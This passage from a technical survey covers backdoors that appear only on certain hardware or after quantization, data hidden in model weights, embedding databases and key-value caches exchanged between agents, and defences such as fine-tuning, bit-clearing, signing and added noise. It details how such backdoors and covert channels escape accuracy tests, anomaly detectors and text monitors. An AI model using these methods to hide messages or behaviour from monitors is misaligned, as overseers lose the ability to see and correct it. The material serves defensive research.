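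The altered classifiers kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the alteration. Möller and colleagues also tried to make a classifier mislabel the picture on exactly one device and label it correctly on all the others. This worked 90% to 99% of the time for the ResNet and EfficientNet classifiers and 64% to 93% of the time for the vision transformer.

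They then tested four countermeasures. The simplest was random noise on the input picture. The backdoors survived noise of up to about 1,000 ULPs, which in float32 is roughly 0.01% of a number's value, and failed rapidly beyond that. Changing the batch size was unreliable: depending on the classifier and the devices, about 100%, 50%, 20% or none of the backdoors still worked. Mixed precision, which runs parts of a float32 model in a 16-bit format, and fine-tuning, which means a little further training, gave these results:

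| Backdoors still working after | Vision transformer | EfficientNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | about 25% | about 20% | about 10% |
| One step of fine-tuning | 5.98% | 0.00% | 0.34% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.62% | 0.00% | 0.22% |

Möller and colleagues recommend fine-tuning. Each step used only 256 ordinary images, but fine-tuning produces a new model that needs its own tests. Their measure counts a backdoor as defeated once the two devices give the same label, even if that label is wrong. The figures therefore show how often the dependence on hardware disappeared, and the correct label may have been restored less often.

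### Tracing a disagreement across machines

When a model gives different results on two devices, an investigator can find which layers cause the difference by starting the computation on one device and finishing it on the other. Möller and colleagues ran a picture through the first $i$ layers on one device, copied the result to the second device and ran the remaining layers there. They repeated this for every $i$ and recorded one label's score minus the other's.

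Suppose a model scores "cat" 0.003 above "dog" on device A but 0.002 below it on device B. If the first five layers run on A and the rest on B, "cat" still scores 0.002 below "dog". If the sixth layer also runs on A, "cat" scores 0.003 above "dog". The disagreement must therefore come from a difference in how the two devices compute layer 6.

Real results were rarely this clear. In the ResNet and EfficientNet classifiers, the gap between the scores rose and fell from layer to layer and happened to cross zero, but no single layer caused the crossing. In the vision transformer, the first layer caused most of the shift on some pairs of devices, but on other pairs that layer gave identical results.

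The layer where the numbers diverge may not be the layer that someone altered. When Möller and colleagues changed only the vision transformer's first layer, the success rate fell only from 96% to 95%, and the backdoors worked even on devices that computed that layer identically. The altered layer had made the model sensitive to small differences that arose later. Tracing shows where the numbers diverge, but identifying the changed weights requires comparing the model with an earlier copy.

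### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Quantization gives an attacker much larger differences to work with. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore have the same quantized version, even though they may behave differently. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* and call the problem the validation–deployment gap. It arises when someone tests the full-precision model, quantizes it and deploys the result without testing again.

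*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in image classifiers. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was the first to demonstrate it in language models, and *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) achieved higher success rates. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can leave the language model itself unchanged and plant the behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people download to specialise a model for one task.

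The table gives examples of what they achieved. INT8 is an 8-bit format, while FP4 and NF4 are two different 4-bit formats.

| Study | Behaviour measured | Before quantization | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | ResNet18 labels images correctly | 93.2% | 10.0% (8-bit) |
| Egashira and colleagues | StarCoder-3b writes secure code | 82.6% | 2.8% (INT8) |
| Egashira and colleagues | Gemma-2b mentions McDonald's | 0.13% | 74.7% (FP4) |
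| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B goes along with harmful requests | 2.5% | 96.15% (NF4) |
| Dardini and colleagues | M2M100 swaps "friend" and "enemy" in translation | 0% | 85.02% (NF4) |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral-7B with adapter labels bad financial news neutral | 1.33% | 100% (FP4) |

At full precision, the altered models could look better than the originals. The unaltered StarCoder-3b wrote secure code in 70.5% of tests, so a buyer comparing it with the altered version at full precision would have preferred the altered one. Quantized models kept most of their scores on general benchmarks. However, Dardini and colleagues' translation models lost 5 to 6 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, a drop that a strict acceptance test might have caught.

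Some of these rates need careful interpretation. Song and colleagues counted an answer to a harmful request as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase, so useless answers would also count. Their highest rates across all models were 97.69% on that measure, 92.40% for inserting advertisements and 86.00% for refusing harmless requests. Dardini and colleagues used artificial military messages with a small, regular vocabulary, which probably made the swap easier to teach. Nearly all the language models in these studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

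Using a trusted base model doesn't protect against a malicious adapter. Li and colleagues tested such adapters for content moderation, financial sentiment and choosing which software function to call. At full precision, the adapters made the intended wrong decision in at most 7.33% of targeted cases, and an honest adapter did no better on the task with that highest rate. Across five ways of quantizing the base model to 4 bits, the rate was between 47.67% and 100%. At 8 bits it was 12% to 16%. Standard statistics of the adapters' weights were almost the same as for honest adapters, so checking them wouldn't have revealed the attack. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends quantization-triggered attacks to agents, which are models that act through software tools.

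A backdoor can work much better in one number format than in another with the same number of bits. Dardini and colleagues built a backdoor for INT8 into a translation model called NLLB. The backdoor swapped 83.99% of the friend-or-enemy terms in INT8, 46.33% in NF4 and 5.12% in FP4, although NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits. In another model, M2M100, a backdoor built for INT8 nearly disappeared in every 4-bit format. Finding no backdoor in one 4-bit format is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean in another.

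### Removing quantization backdoors

Egashira and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights before quantization could remove the backdoor. The quantized Phi-2 model wrote secure code in 18.5% of tests without noise and in 97.5% with noise of standard deviation 0.001. Noise of 0.0001 raised the rate to only 32.6%, while noise of 0.01 cut the model's score on a programming test from about 44% to 14%. An owner who doesn't know about the backdoor can't measure its success rate, so they can't use that rate to choose the noise level.

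Noise also fails against a newer backdoor attack that works differently from earlier ones. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared several defences against it. The attack succeeded 68.17% of the time after quantization, and noise of 0.001 reduced this only to 58.67%. QuantGuard, a defence that adjusts how each weight is rounded, left it at 69.42%, while ReQOR's own defence reduced it to 0.33%.

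ReQOR compares the output of each part of the quantized model with the full-precision part's output for the same input. It finds the directions in which the outputs differ most and restores the full-precision result along those directions. It needs only 50 harmless prompts and no knowledge of the attack. Restoring every direction it found raised average memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 gigabytes. Restoring just 32 directions per part used 2.90 gigabytes and left the newer backdoor working 6.92% of the time.

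Seo and colleagues also tested ReQOR on three earlier attacks, in four language models and three formats. With all directions restored, the attacks' success rate was below 4% in most settings, and the highest average was 11.34%. The method assumes that the full-precision model behaves well, since it copies that model's results. Seo and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it and kept the differences small on harmless prompts.

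Further training is the other defence with good results. Hong and colleagues found that only retraining consistently removed their backdoors, and that retraining just the last layer wasn't enough. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their malicious adapters on the quantized base model with at most 256 trusted examples. The attacks' average success rate fell from 75.34% to 5.93% for content moderation, from 98.53% to 0.53% for financial sentiment and from 94.40% to zero for choosing functions. Deleting the smallest 10% of the adapter's weights changed the rates by less than half a percentage point. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes removing such backdoors by arithmetic on the weights.

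### Planted behaviour and ordinary damage

Researchers planted all the backdoors in these studies, so the results show what a set of weights can be made to do but are weak evidence of what training produces by itself. The unaltered models that the researchers used for comparison are better evidence of that.

Those models changed very little in the ways the attackers wanted. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3.27% of harmful requests in float32 and between 2.69% and 4.81% after quantization. With Li and colleagues' benign adapters, the rate of the targeted wrong decision rose by at most about 4 percentage points. Hong and colleagues' unaltered classifiers lost less than 1 point of accuracy at 8 bits.

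Ordinary quantization can severely reduce a model's accuracy, so a collapse after quantization doesn't prove tampering. One of Hong and colleagues' unaltered classifiers, a MobileNetV2, fell from 42.4% accuracy to 2.0% when quantized to 4 bits. A specific new behaviour in a model that otherwise works well is much more suspicious, particularly if an untouched model of the same design doesn't show it in the same format.

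Accidental cases should also be rare because backpropagation ignores rounding, so ordinary training gives the model no direct signal to behave differently in another format. Quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding, does provide such a signal, but developers use it to make the two versions agree. None of these studies tested whether penalising a model for setting off a monitor in one format could push the unwanted behaviour into another. A developer who trains against a monitor at full precision and deploys at 4 bits would need to test this directly.

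### Testing the deployed version

The check starts with a list of every configuration in use. "4-bit" alone is too vague an entry because a backdoor's success can also depend on how the model was quantized. Some quantization methods use sample text to decide how to round the weights. In Li and colleagues' function-choosing task, changing only that text cut the backdoor's success rate from 96.80% to 32.80% under one method. Under another method, merging the adapter into the base model before quantizing cut it from 92.80% to 1.60%. Each entry should therefore give the format, the quantization method and its settings, any adapters, the software, the device and the range of batch sizes. Quantizing the model once and deploying that exact file everywhere keeps the list short.

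The tester then runs the same prompts through the full-precision model and each deployed version, and compares the answers prompt by prompt. Li and colleagues sort the prompts into groups and calculate, for each group,

$$H = \frac{\text{answers that were acceptable before quantization and aren't afterwards}}{\text{all prompts in the group}}$$

Grouping the prompts keeps a narrow failure from being hidden in an average. If 45 of 60 prompts go wrong in one group and none in seven other groups of the same size, $H$ is 75% for that group, but overall accuracy falls by only about 9 points. Li and colleagues rejected an adapter if any group's $H$ exceeded 12.5% or 50%, depending on the task. This caught 99% to 100% of the malicious adapters. The false-alarm rate was zero in 13 of 15 settings, and 1% and 4% in the other two. But the malicious adapters targeted whole categories that the test prompts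 covered. A backdoor that affected a tenth of one category would have stayed below both limits.

Seo and colleagues found that even ordinary quantization changes a model's hidden states, so a monitor's alarm threshold chosen at full precision may be wrong afterwards. For example, if a probe raises an alarm above a score of 2 and quantization lowers every score by 0.3, cases that used to score 2.2 now score 1.9 and pass unnoticed. The tester should set the threshold using hidden states from the deployed version, and measure missed cases and false alarms separately in each configuration. Comparing the probe's scores for the same prompt before and after quantization also helps, because a large shift on one kind of prompt deserves a closer look.

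Seo and colleagues found that quantization shifted the hidden states of backdoored models further from their full-precision values than it did those of clean models. The researchers had clean copies for comparison, which a model's owner usually won't have. The layers with the most extra drift also varied from case to case, so no universal threshold marks drift as suspicious.

To trace a disagreement between formats, the investigator has to separate the error that a layer adds from the error it inherits. If $f_F$ and $f_Q$ are the full-precision and quantized versions of a layer, and $x_F$ and $x_Q$ are the inputs they receive, then

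$$f_F(x_F) - f_Q(x_Q) = \underbrace{f_F(x_Q) - f_Q(x_Q)}_{\text{added by this layer}} + \underbrace{f_F(x_F) - f_F(x_Q)}_{\text{inherited}}$$

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 0.26 at full precision and by 0.3 after quantization, and the two versions receive inputs of 10 and 11 respectively. The outputs are 2.6 and 3.3, a difference of −0.7. Feeding 11 to both versions gives 2.86 and 3.3, so the layer added −0.44 and the other −0.26 came from the different inputs. The layers to examine are those that add unusually large errors on the suspicious prompts compared with ordinary prompts. Restoring full precision in those layers alone shows whether the behaviour depends on them.

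These checks work best for backdoors that affect many inputs. A hardware-triggered backdoor may affect a single picture, which a test set is unlikely to contain. But the small numerical differences between devices can change the result only if the picture's top two labels are almost tied. The operator can log near-ties during normal use and run those inputs again on a second type of device. Most near-ties will be harmless, so a disagreement between devices is only a reason to look further.

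## Inspecting saved weights, stored embeddings and caches passed between models

Information is much easier to hide in the low-order digits of numbers in a file than in a running network, where those digits are disturbed by rounding and are hard for later layers to read. Computers copy files exactly, and anyone who has the file can read any bit with ordinary software. Without noise, the capacity is the number of bits that someone can change without interfering with the file's normal use.

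A model's numbers leave it as saved weights, vectors for searching documents, and caches that one model passes to another. In studies of these files, researchers planted most of the hidden data themselves, though caches also leak private text as a by-product.

### Training data hidden in weights

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, considered a company that trains a model on private data using code from an outside supplier. The code can't contact the supplier, but the company later publishes the model. The researchers showed that the code could hide the data in the low-order bits of the model's 32-bit weights, so the supplier could extract it from the published model.

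An image classifier with 460,000 weights had 18 spare bits in each, or 8.3 million in total. A text classifier with 2.6 million weights had 22 spare bits in each, or 57.2 million in total, and these held 70% of its training documents in compressed form. In every test of this method, accuracy stayed within 0.17 percentage points of the original and the hidden data could be recovered without errors. A float32 fraction has 23 bits, so these models needed only the top one to five. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites similar measurements for ten other types of model, which had 19 to 27 spare bits out of 32.

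Those figures mostly no longer apply, because language models usually come in 16-bit formats with far fewer spare bits per weight. But these models have far more weights, and one spare bit in each of 8 billion weights adds up to a gigabyte.

### Clearing the bits

The simplest remedy is to overwrite the spare bits. If this replaces every bit that could hold hidden data, and the new values don't depend on that data, an attacker can't recover any of it. Error-correcting codes don't help, because they need some of the encoded data to survive.

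Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *GrayShield*, compared this with other treatments. They hid two pieces of malware in the lowest 19 bits of four transformers' weights, using five encodings, some with protection against errors. After each treatment they counted how many hidden bits were still correct, where 50% is what guessing would achieve:

| Treatment | Hidden bits still correct | Time |
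|---|---|---|
| Overwriting with a varied pattern (GrayShield) | 50.0% | 0.05 s |
| Overwriting with one fixed pattern | 50.0% | 0.04 s |
| Rounding to 8 bits and back | 50.2% | 0.9 s |
| Fine-tuning | 54.5% | 13 s |
| Random noise | 61.8% | 0.6 s |
| Random bit flips | 98.3% | 2.6 s |

On average, each treatment changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

A lot of hidden data may survive fine-tuning, even though the share of bits that still match afterward, 54.5%, is close to the 50% expected by chance. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so it probably randomizes the lowest bits and leaves the higher ones intact. If an average of 1.7 of the 19 hidden bits in each weight survived and the rest became random, 54.5% would match. In a model with 100 million weights, the surviving bits would total about 21 megabytes.

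Overwriting low-order bits removes only the data hidden in those bits. Foundjem and colleagues tested 32-bit models with at most 125 million weights, and they haven't shown how many bits a 16-bit model can lose. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov also hid data in the signs of weights, which don't change when low-order bits are cleared. In another method, which didn't rely on particular bits, they trained a classifier to give prearranged answers to artificial inputs, then recovered 17 face images from it at one bit per query.

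Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, remove hidden data by reordering the weights without changing their values. Suppose a layer computes $5f(2x) + 7f(3x)$, where each term is one neuron. Swapping the neurons gives $7f(3x) + 5f(2x)$, which is the same function with every weight in a different place. A program that reads the hidden data in its original order then gets nonsense. Wood and Stringer found reorderings that move every weight in a language model, while earlier methods moved less than two thirds.

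They also showed that row order can carry a message. A table with $n$ distinct rows has $n!$ possible orders, enough for $\log_2(n!)$ bits, or about 43,000 bits for 4,096 rows. Clearing low-order bits wouldn't remove this message, but randomly reordering the rows does. Reordering changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the model's results, but by less than quantization that developers consider nearly lossless.

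Data hidden in weights does nothing until a program extracts it. So far, according to Wood and Stringer, real attackers have typically used the simpler method of putting malicious code elsewhere in the download. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a scan of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that monitored what each model did when loaded and found 41 malicious ones. One was presented as a Qwen2 model, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. People downloaded it 108 times in three days. It therefore makes sense to check file sizes and refuse formats that can run code before searching the low-order bits.

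### Data hidden in a vector database

An embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a text. A search system stores one for each passage, turns the user's question into another, and returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) considers an insider who can write to a database of these vectors and read its backups, but can't take the documents out because the company scans them. The insider hides the data in slight changes to the vectors.

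Wanger tested how well a defender could detect altered vectors using two off-the-shelf anomaly detectors, each fitted to clean vectors. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random altered vector as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The vectors came from an OpenAI model and had 3,072 entries, typically about 0.018 in size. The better detector scored 1.00 with noise of 0.01 per entry and 0.80 with noise of 0.005. Adding the same offset to every vector also gave a score of 1.00. The detectors missed small changes in length, but if a model always produces vectors of length 1, measuring the length would expose these changes.

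Rotations, which turn a vector without changing its length, were harder to detect. Both detectors performed at chance on small rotations. Larger payloads needed larger rotations, which moved the vectors away from the region where real embeddings cluster. The better detector scored 0.58 at 64 bytes per vector, about 0.92 at 256 and at least 0.99 at 512. When Wanger repeated the test on artificial random vectors, which don't cluster, the detectors stayed near chance even at 1,920 bytes.

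The first detectors were trained on only 27 clean vectors. When trained on 6,705 clean vectors from another model, the better detector scored at least 0.83 for 64-byte payloads and 0.99 for 128-byte payloads. Wanger attributes this to the larger training set, but these vectors had only 768 entries, so the same payload also changed them more. With a 64-byte payload, the cosine similarity between altered and original vectors was 0.90, compared with 0.98 for the longer vectors.

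A detector with a good score can still raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean vectors, it would raise 10,000 false alarms in a database of a million clean vectors. Someone who knows how a detector works may also be able to evade it. When Wanger used full knowledge of a detector to adjust the changes, the altered vectors scored as more normal than the clean ones. Wanger didn't test whether changes chosen this way could also carry a message.

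Eight-bit storage didn't remove the hidden data. The database Qdrant searches 8-bit copies for speed but returns the full-precision originals on request. Even when Wanger rounded the vectors themselves to 8 bits, their similarity to the originals stayed the same to three decimal places. Product quantization, a coarser method, replaces each section of a vector with the closest match from a fixed list. It reduced the similarity to between 0.76 and 0.88, even for clean vectors, so it probably destroys much of a hidden message. Wanger measured only similarity in that test and didn't try to decode a message.

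The rotation method is also limited because the recipient needs both the original vector and the altered one to read the message. The method therefore suits an insider who supplied the documents, but not an outsider who steals only the database.

### Why larger payloads are easier to detect

Someone hiding data has to keep its effect smaller than the carrier's natural variation. Suppose a clean file has 10,000 last bits, and 60% of them are normally 0. The number of zeros will vary from file to file around 6,000, with a standard deviation of

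$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 49$$

An encrypted message has about equal numbers of zeros and ones, so each bit it replaces lowers the expected number of zeros by 0.1. A 490-bit message lowers it by 49, or one standard deviation, a drop that could easily happen by chance.

If the file is 100 times larger, the standard deviation grows only tenfold, to 490, so a message ten times longer, or 4,900 bits, stands out as much as the original did. If the sender instead kept the same share of message bits, the message would have 49,000 bits and shift the count by ten standard deviations.

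Under the square-root law of steganography, a carrier four times as large can hold only twice the payload at the same risk of detection, so the payload per element halves (*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, 2021). The exact form of the law depends on the setting. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender can typically change on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ elements safely, and those changes can hide on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$ bits.

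The law assumes that the sender can't imitate a clean carrier perfectly. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey, explains that a sender who knows the exact distribution of clean carriers can match it, leaving nothing to detect. In the example, the sender would encode the message so that 60% of its bits were 0. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt", since in some models the safe payload grows in proportion to the carrier's size. The safe payload also depends on the carrier's content. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) points out that a smooth image hides much less than a textured one of the same size.

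The last bits of weights trained in float32 may be close to that exception, because they tend to look random, as an encrypted message does. But if someone converted the weights from bfloat16 to float32 without further training, the last 16 bits of every weight should be 0. Any other value there shows that something changed the file after the conversion.

The square-root law is also a reason for a defender to combine evidence from many vectors. If scores follow a bell curve, a score of 0.58, like the one for 64-byte payloads, means that altered vectors score only about 0.29 standard deviations higher than clean ones on average. That is too small a difference to judge a single vector by, but the average of 100 independent altered vectors would be 2.9 standard errors above the clean average, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

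### Agents that exchange caches instead of text

When a transformer processes text, its attention heads compute a key vector and a value vector for each token, which the model uses to look up information for later tokens. It stores these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains that if one AI agent sends its cache to another, the receiver can continue as if it had processed everything the sender had.

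Passing caches between models can save time. *KVCOMM* (2025) reports that reusing caches made prompt processing about 6.7 times faster with three agents. Caches also keep details that a written message leaves out. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) gave each agent part of the evidence for a question and had a coordinator combine what they sent. On 7,405 questions, Qwen3-4B answered 45.0% correctly with caches and 24.4% with text. The text messages were short, so longer ones might have closed some of the gap. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) extends cache passing to agents that run different models. Its method outperformed text and an earlier cache method in 33 of 36 combinations of Qwen3 models and tasks.

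When models pass caches instead of text, a text monitor has less to read. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), four agents work in turn and only the last one writes text. The caches are also large, averaging 279 megabytes per question in Brito and Baquero's main test. An outside program could read data hidden in any bit of such a file. A receiving model would have to read it through its attention layers, so it would have the usual trouble reading low-order digits.

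In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) try to limit the private information a cache carries. They train one network to reconstruct an agent's private inputs from its cache and another to alter the cache so that the reconstruction fails but the information needed for the task remains. With four Qwen3-4B agents on a privacy benchmark, the success rate of reconstruction attacks fell from 87.1% to 21.6%. The task score barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71, but helpfulness fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The method protects inputs that someone has marked as private, and the results apply only to the attacks tested. It wasn't designed to find a code that two agents had agreed on.

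Other defences are designed to detect tampering. Brito and Baquero showed that an attacker could change an agent's cache while the text sent with it still looked normal. A filter that rejected unusually large values caught crude changes but missed changes tuned to keep the values at a normal size. Those missed changes cut correct answers from 32.3% to 7.7%. Brito and Baquero then attached a code to each cache, computed from its contents and a secret key. Checking the codes accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. But a compromised agent that holds the key can produce a valid code for a bad cache.

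*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a fragile watermark, a faint pattern that depends on a secret key and breaks when someone alters the cache. The watermark verified all 1,500 transfers without a false alarm. When an attacker altered 17 of 36 layers, it identified exactly those layers. An agent can still add a valid watermark to its own bad cache, and checks further along the chain only partly solve this.

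The watermark is itself a hidden signal. Nine statistical tests failed to detect it without the key, and it didn't noticeably reduce the agents' accuracy. It carries no message beyond marking the cache as genuine, but it shows that a cache can contain a pattern that ordinary statistical tests miss.

### Signing, recomputing, comparing and clearing

The first safeguard is to sign the numbers as soon as the model produces them. Wanger proposes a signature that covers each vector, a fingerprint of its source text and the name of the model. Changing even one bit of the vector afterwards makes the signature invalid. The same approach works for weights and caches. Signing fails if an attacker holds the signing key or alters the numbers before anyone signs them. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis stress that a signature proves who published a vector but not that the vector matches its text.

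The defender can check that stored vectors match their texts by recomputing a sample. This catches rotations that anomaly detectors miss, because it compares each sampled vector with its correct value. Recomputed values differ in their last digits even for untampered vectors, so the check needs some tolerance. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.999 would still reject the 64-byte rotations in Wanger's tests, which left similarities of 0.90 or 0.98.

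The tolerance should be as tight as honest variation allows. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied attacks that shift a vector within the tolerance so that a search ranks the wrong passage first. A threshold loose enough to accept the difference between 8-bit and 32-bit versions of a small embedding model left 98% to 100% of queries vulnerable. They propose a stricter check for databases that store coarse codes. The verifier computes its own code for each vector, allows a mismatch only where a value lies near a rounding boundary, and then stores its own code instead of the publisher's. The check accepted every honestly computed vector in their samples on three platforms. Storing the verifier's code leaves the publisher no spare bits in the code to hide information in, and is a version of Lampson's first remedy, in which the customer dictates what goes into the channel.

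The right sample size depends on how many vectors someone might have altered. If a fraction $f$ of them are altered, a random sample of $k$ includes at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

A sample of 300 vectors has a 95% chance of catching a change if 1% of the vectors were altered, but only about a 1.5% chance if 50 out of a million were. A defender worried about a few valuable documents should recompute all the vectors for those documents.

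If the system records each agent's input, caches can be checked in a similar way, by running the same model on that input again. Recomputing weights would mean repeating the training, so the best reference for them is an original copy from the developer, or a fingerprint of that copy published somewhere the attacker couldn't change it.

Comparing distributions is useful when no original is available. The clean examples should come from the same model and similar texts, because Wanger's results on random vectors differed greatly from those on real ones. The comparison should cover lengths and last bits as well as the detectors' scores, and should pool vectors from the same source or date.

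The owner of a set of weights can clear the low-order bits even if nothing looks suspicious, and can also reorder the weights to remove messages stored in their positions. Either step invalidates the original signature, so the owner should verify that signature first, then test the cleaned model and sign the new file.

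## Adding noise and limiting precision

Overwriting the spare bits of a weights file destroys any message hidden there, even if nobody has detected it. Similarly, an operator can add random noise to a running model's hidden states or store them in a coarser format. Both methods reduce how much information a hidden channel can carry, and the operator doesn't have to locate the channel first. But they also make numbers the model needs less accurate, and neither eliminates the channel.

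### Wardens who change the message

The warden in the prisoners' problem reads each letter and decides whether to pass it on. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* contrasts this passive warden with an active one, who alters letters on the way. Postal censors in the Second World War shifted the hands of watches, replaced loose stamps and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", probably because the choice of word was the message.

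According to Anderson and Petitcolas, an active warden can block a channel completely if the warden understands the letters as well as the prisoners do and the innocent content separates cleanly from the parts that are free to vary. The last bits of a 32-bit weights file come close to meeting both conditions. A hidden state doesn't, because nobody fully knows which parts of it the later layers depend on. In that case, the warden can add only as much noise as possible without damaging the innocent content, which reduces the channel's capacity without eliminating it.

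Anderson and Petitcolas describe a sender who stores each message bit as the parity of a block of bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. The sender can set the parity by changing whichever bit in the block is least conspicuous. Suppose each block has ten bits, and the warden, who doesn't know which bits belong together, flips a tenth of all the bits at random. About 35% of the blocks are untouched, and some others get an even number of flips, which leaves their parity unchanged. About 55% of the message bits therefore arrive correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. With an error-correcting code, the sender can still send roughly one reliable bit for every 120 blocks.

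Larger blocks make the message harder to detect but easier to scramble, since one flip spoils the whole block. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found a related weakness in channels without a secret key. The number of errors needed to break such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the carrier's length. If 100 errors break a message spread over 10,000 elements, about 1,000 are enough for one spread over a million, so the share the warden must disturb falls from 1% to 0.1%. In a network, the closest thing to a key is the set of weights that reads the message. The operator has those weights but usually can't tell which ones matter, so it would be unwise to rely on this result.

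### How much gets through added noise

Shannon's formula limits a state with $n$ entries, signal power $S$ and noise power $N$ to $\tfrac{n}{2}\log_2(1 + S/N)$ bits. The operator controls $N$. For a hidden component spread over 4,096 entries, the limits are:

| Amplitude of the noise relative to the hidden component | Bits per state | Bits in 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | about 13,600 | about 13.6 million |
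| Equal | 2,048 | about 2 million |
| 10 times | about 29 | about 29,000 |
| 100 times | about 0.3 | about 300 |

Once the hidden component has only 1% of the noise's power, as in the third row, each further tenfold increase in the noise's amplitude cuts the capacity about a hundredfold. But a model produces a new state for every token, and even 300 bits can encode about 17 tokens.

A sender can get a weak signal through noise by repeating it. Suppose the sender adds 0.1 to every entry to send a 1 and subtracts 0.1 to send a 0, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who guesses from the sign of a single entry is right only 54% of the time. Averaging $k$ entries keeps the signal at 0.1 but reduces the noise's standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 900 entries, it falls to 0.033, and the guess is wrong about once in 740 tries. A state with 4,096 entries has room for four such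 groups, so repetition can carry four fairly reliable bits, and better codes can get closer to 29. A network can easily compute these averages because they are weighted sums, which its layers already compute.

The calculation assumes that the operator adds fresh noise to every state. If the operator adds the same random vector each time, a later layer can learn to subtract it. For a stored vector, however, the operator should add noise once and keep the result, because anyone who can request the vector repeatedly with fresh noise can average the noise away.

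The effect of noise also depends on where it is added. Noise added at layer 10 does nothing to a message that layer 12 writes and layer 15 reads. Covering the whole network requires adding noise at many layers, and this noise accumulates in the residual stream.

### What rounding leaves behind

Rounding seems to remove hidden information more permanently than noise does, because it erases details smaller than the rounding step. For example, if a message is encoded by raising entries by 0.01, an entry of 0.50 becomes 0.51. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 then returns it to 0.5.

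But ordinary entries vary, and some lie close to a rounding boundary. An entry of 0.543 rounds to 0.5, but adding 0.01 makes it 0.553, which rounds to 0.6. The same happens to every value from 0.54 up to 0.55, a tenth of the distance between boundaries. If the message raises all 4,096 entries of a state by 0.01, about 410 of the rounded values therefore rise by 0.1. The average still rises by about 0.01, so a reader who averages over many entries can detect the shift.

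A reader who knows the exact ordinary values can do better, because they can work out which 410 entries are close enough to a boundary to respond. Each of those entries can carry one bit without error. Someone with a copy of the model and identical hardware might know these values.

Randomised rounding, also called stochastic rounding, makes the outcome unpredictable. It rounds 0.53 up to 0.6 with 30% probability and down to 0.5 with 70% probability, so the average result is 0.53. A reader who knows the ordinary values can no longer be certain which entries will respond. For values spread evenly over the grid, the errors are also larger, with a standard deviation of 0.041 compared with 0.029 for fixed rounding. If these errors behave like independent noise, a 0.01 shift can carry up to about 172 bits per state with randomised rounding and 335 with fixed rounding.

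Fixed rounding is the better defence when ordinary values hardly vary. It always rounds both 0.50 and 0.51 to 0.5, whereas randomised rounding turns 0.51 into 0.6 about one time in ten, which preserves the shift on average.

Developers like to use randomised rounding when training in 4-bit formats because it preserves small corrections to the weights on average. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), removing it widened the gap in prediction error between 4-bit and 16-bit training from 0.588% to 0.662%.

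### Noise that changes what networks learn to send

A network trained with noise in its channel can adapt to the noise. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained small networks on a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time. The room contains only a light switch, and the prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has been there. The networks had to invent a meaning for "on" and "off". During training, the switch held a real number, which let corrections pass back from the receiver to the sender. The researchers added noise to this number and then squeezed it into the range from 0 to 1. After training, only the number's sign counted, so the switch carried one bit.

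Without noise, the networks learned messages clustered around the middle of the range. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 split the messages into two groups, close to a binary signal. Foerster and colleagues estimated that two values need to be about six standard deviations apart for the receiver to distinguish them reliably, which is 12 units at this noise level. The usable range was about 10 units wide, so the channel barely had room for two values.

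The amount of noise needed depended on how much reward the networks could gain by packing extra values into a message. In a second task, each network had to send its partner the identity of one of ten digits, which takes four bits. Noise of 0.5 was enough to produce clean bits when the network could send four one-bit messages, but when it could send only one, it still packed extra values into that message. When the researchers then cut the message to a single bit, the score fell to about 70% of its training level. Enough noise always prevented this packing, even when packing would have earned more reward in training. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later found this noise unit to be among the most consistent ways to get discrete messages.

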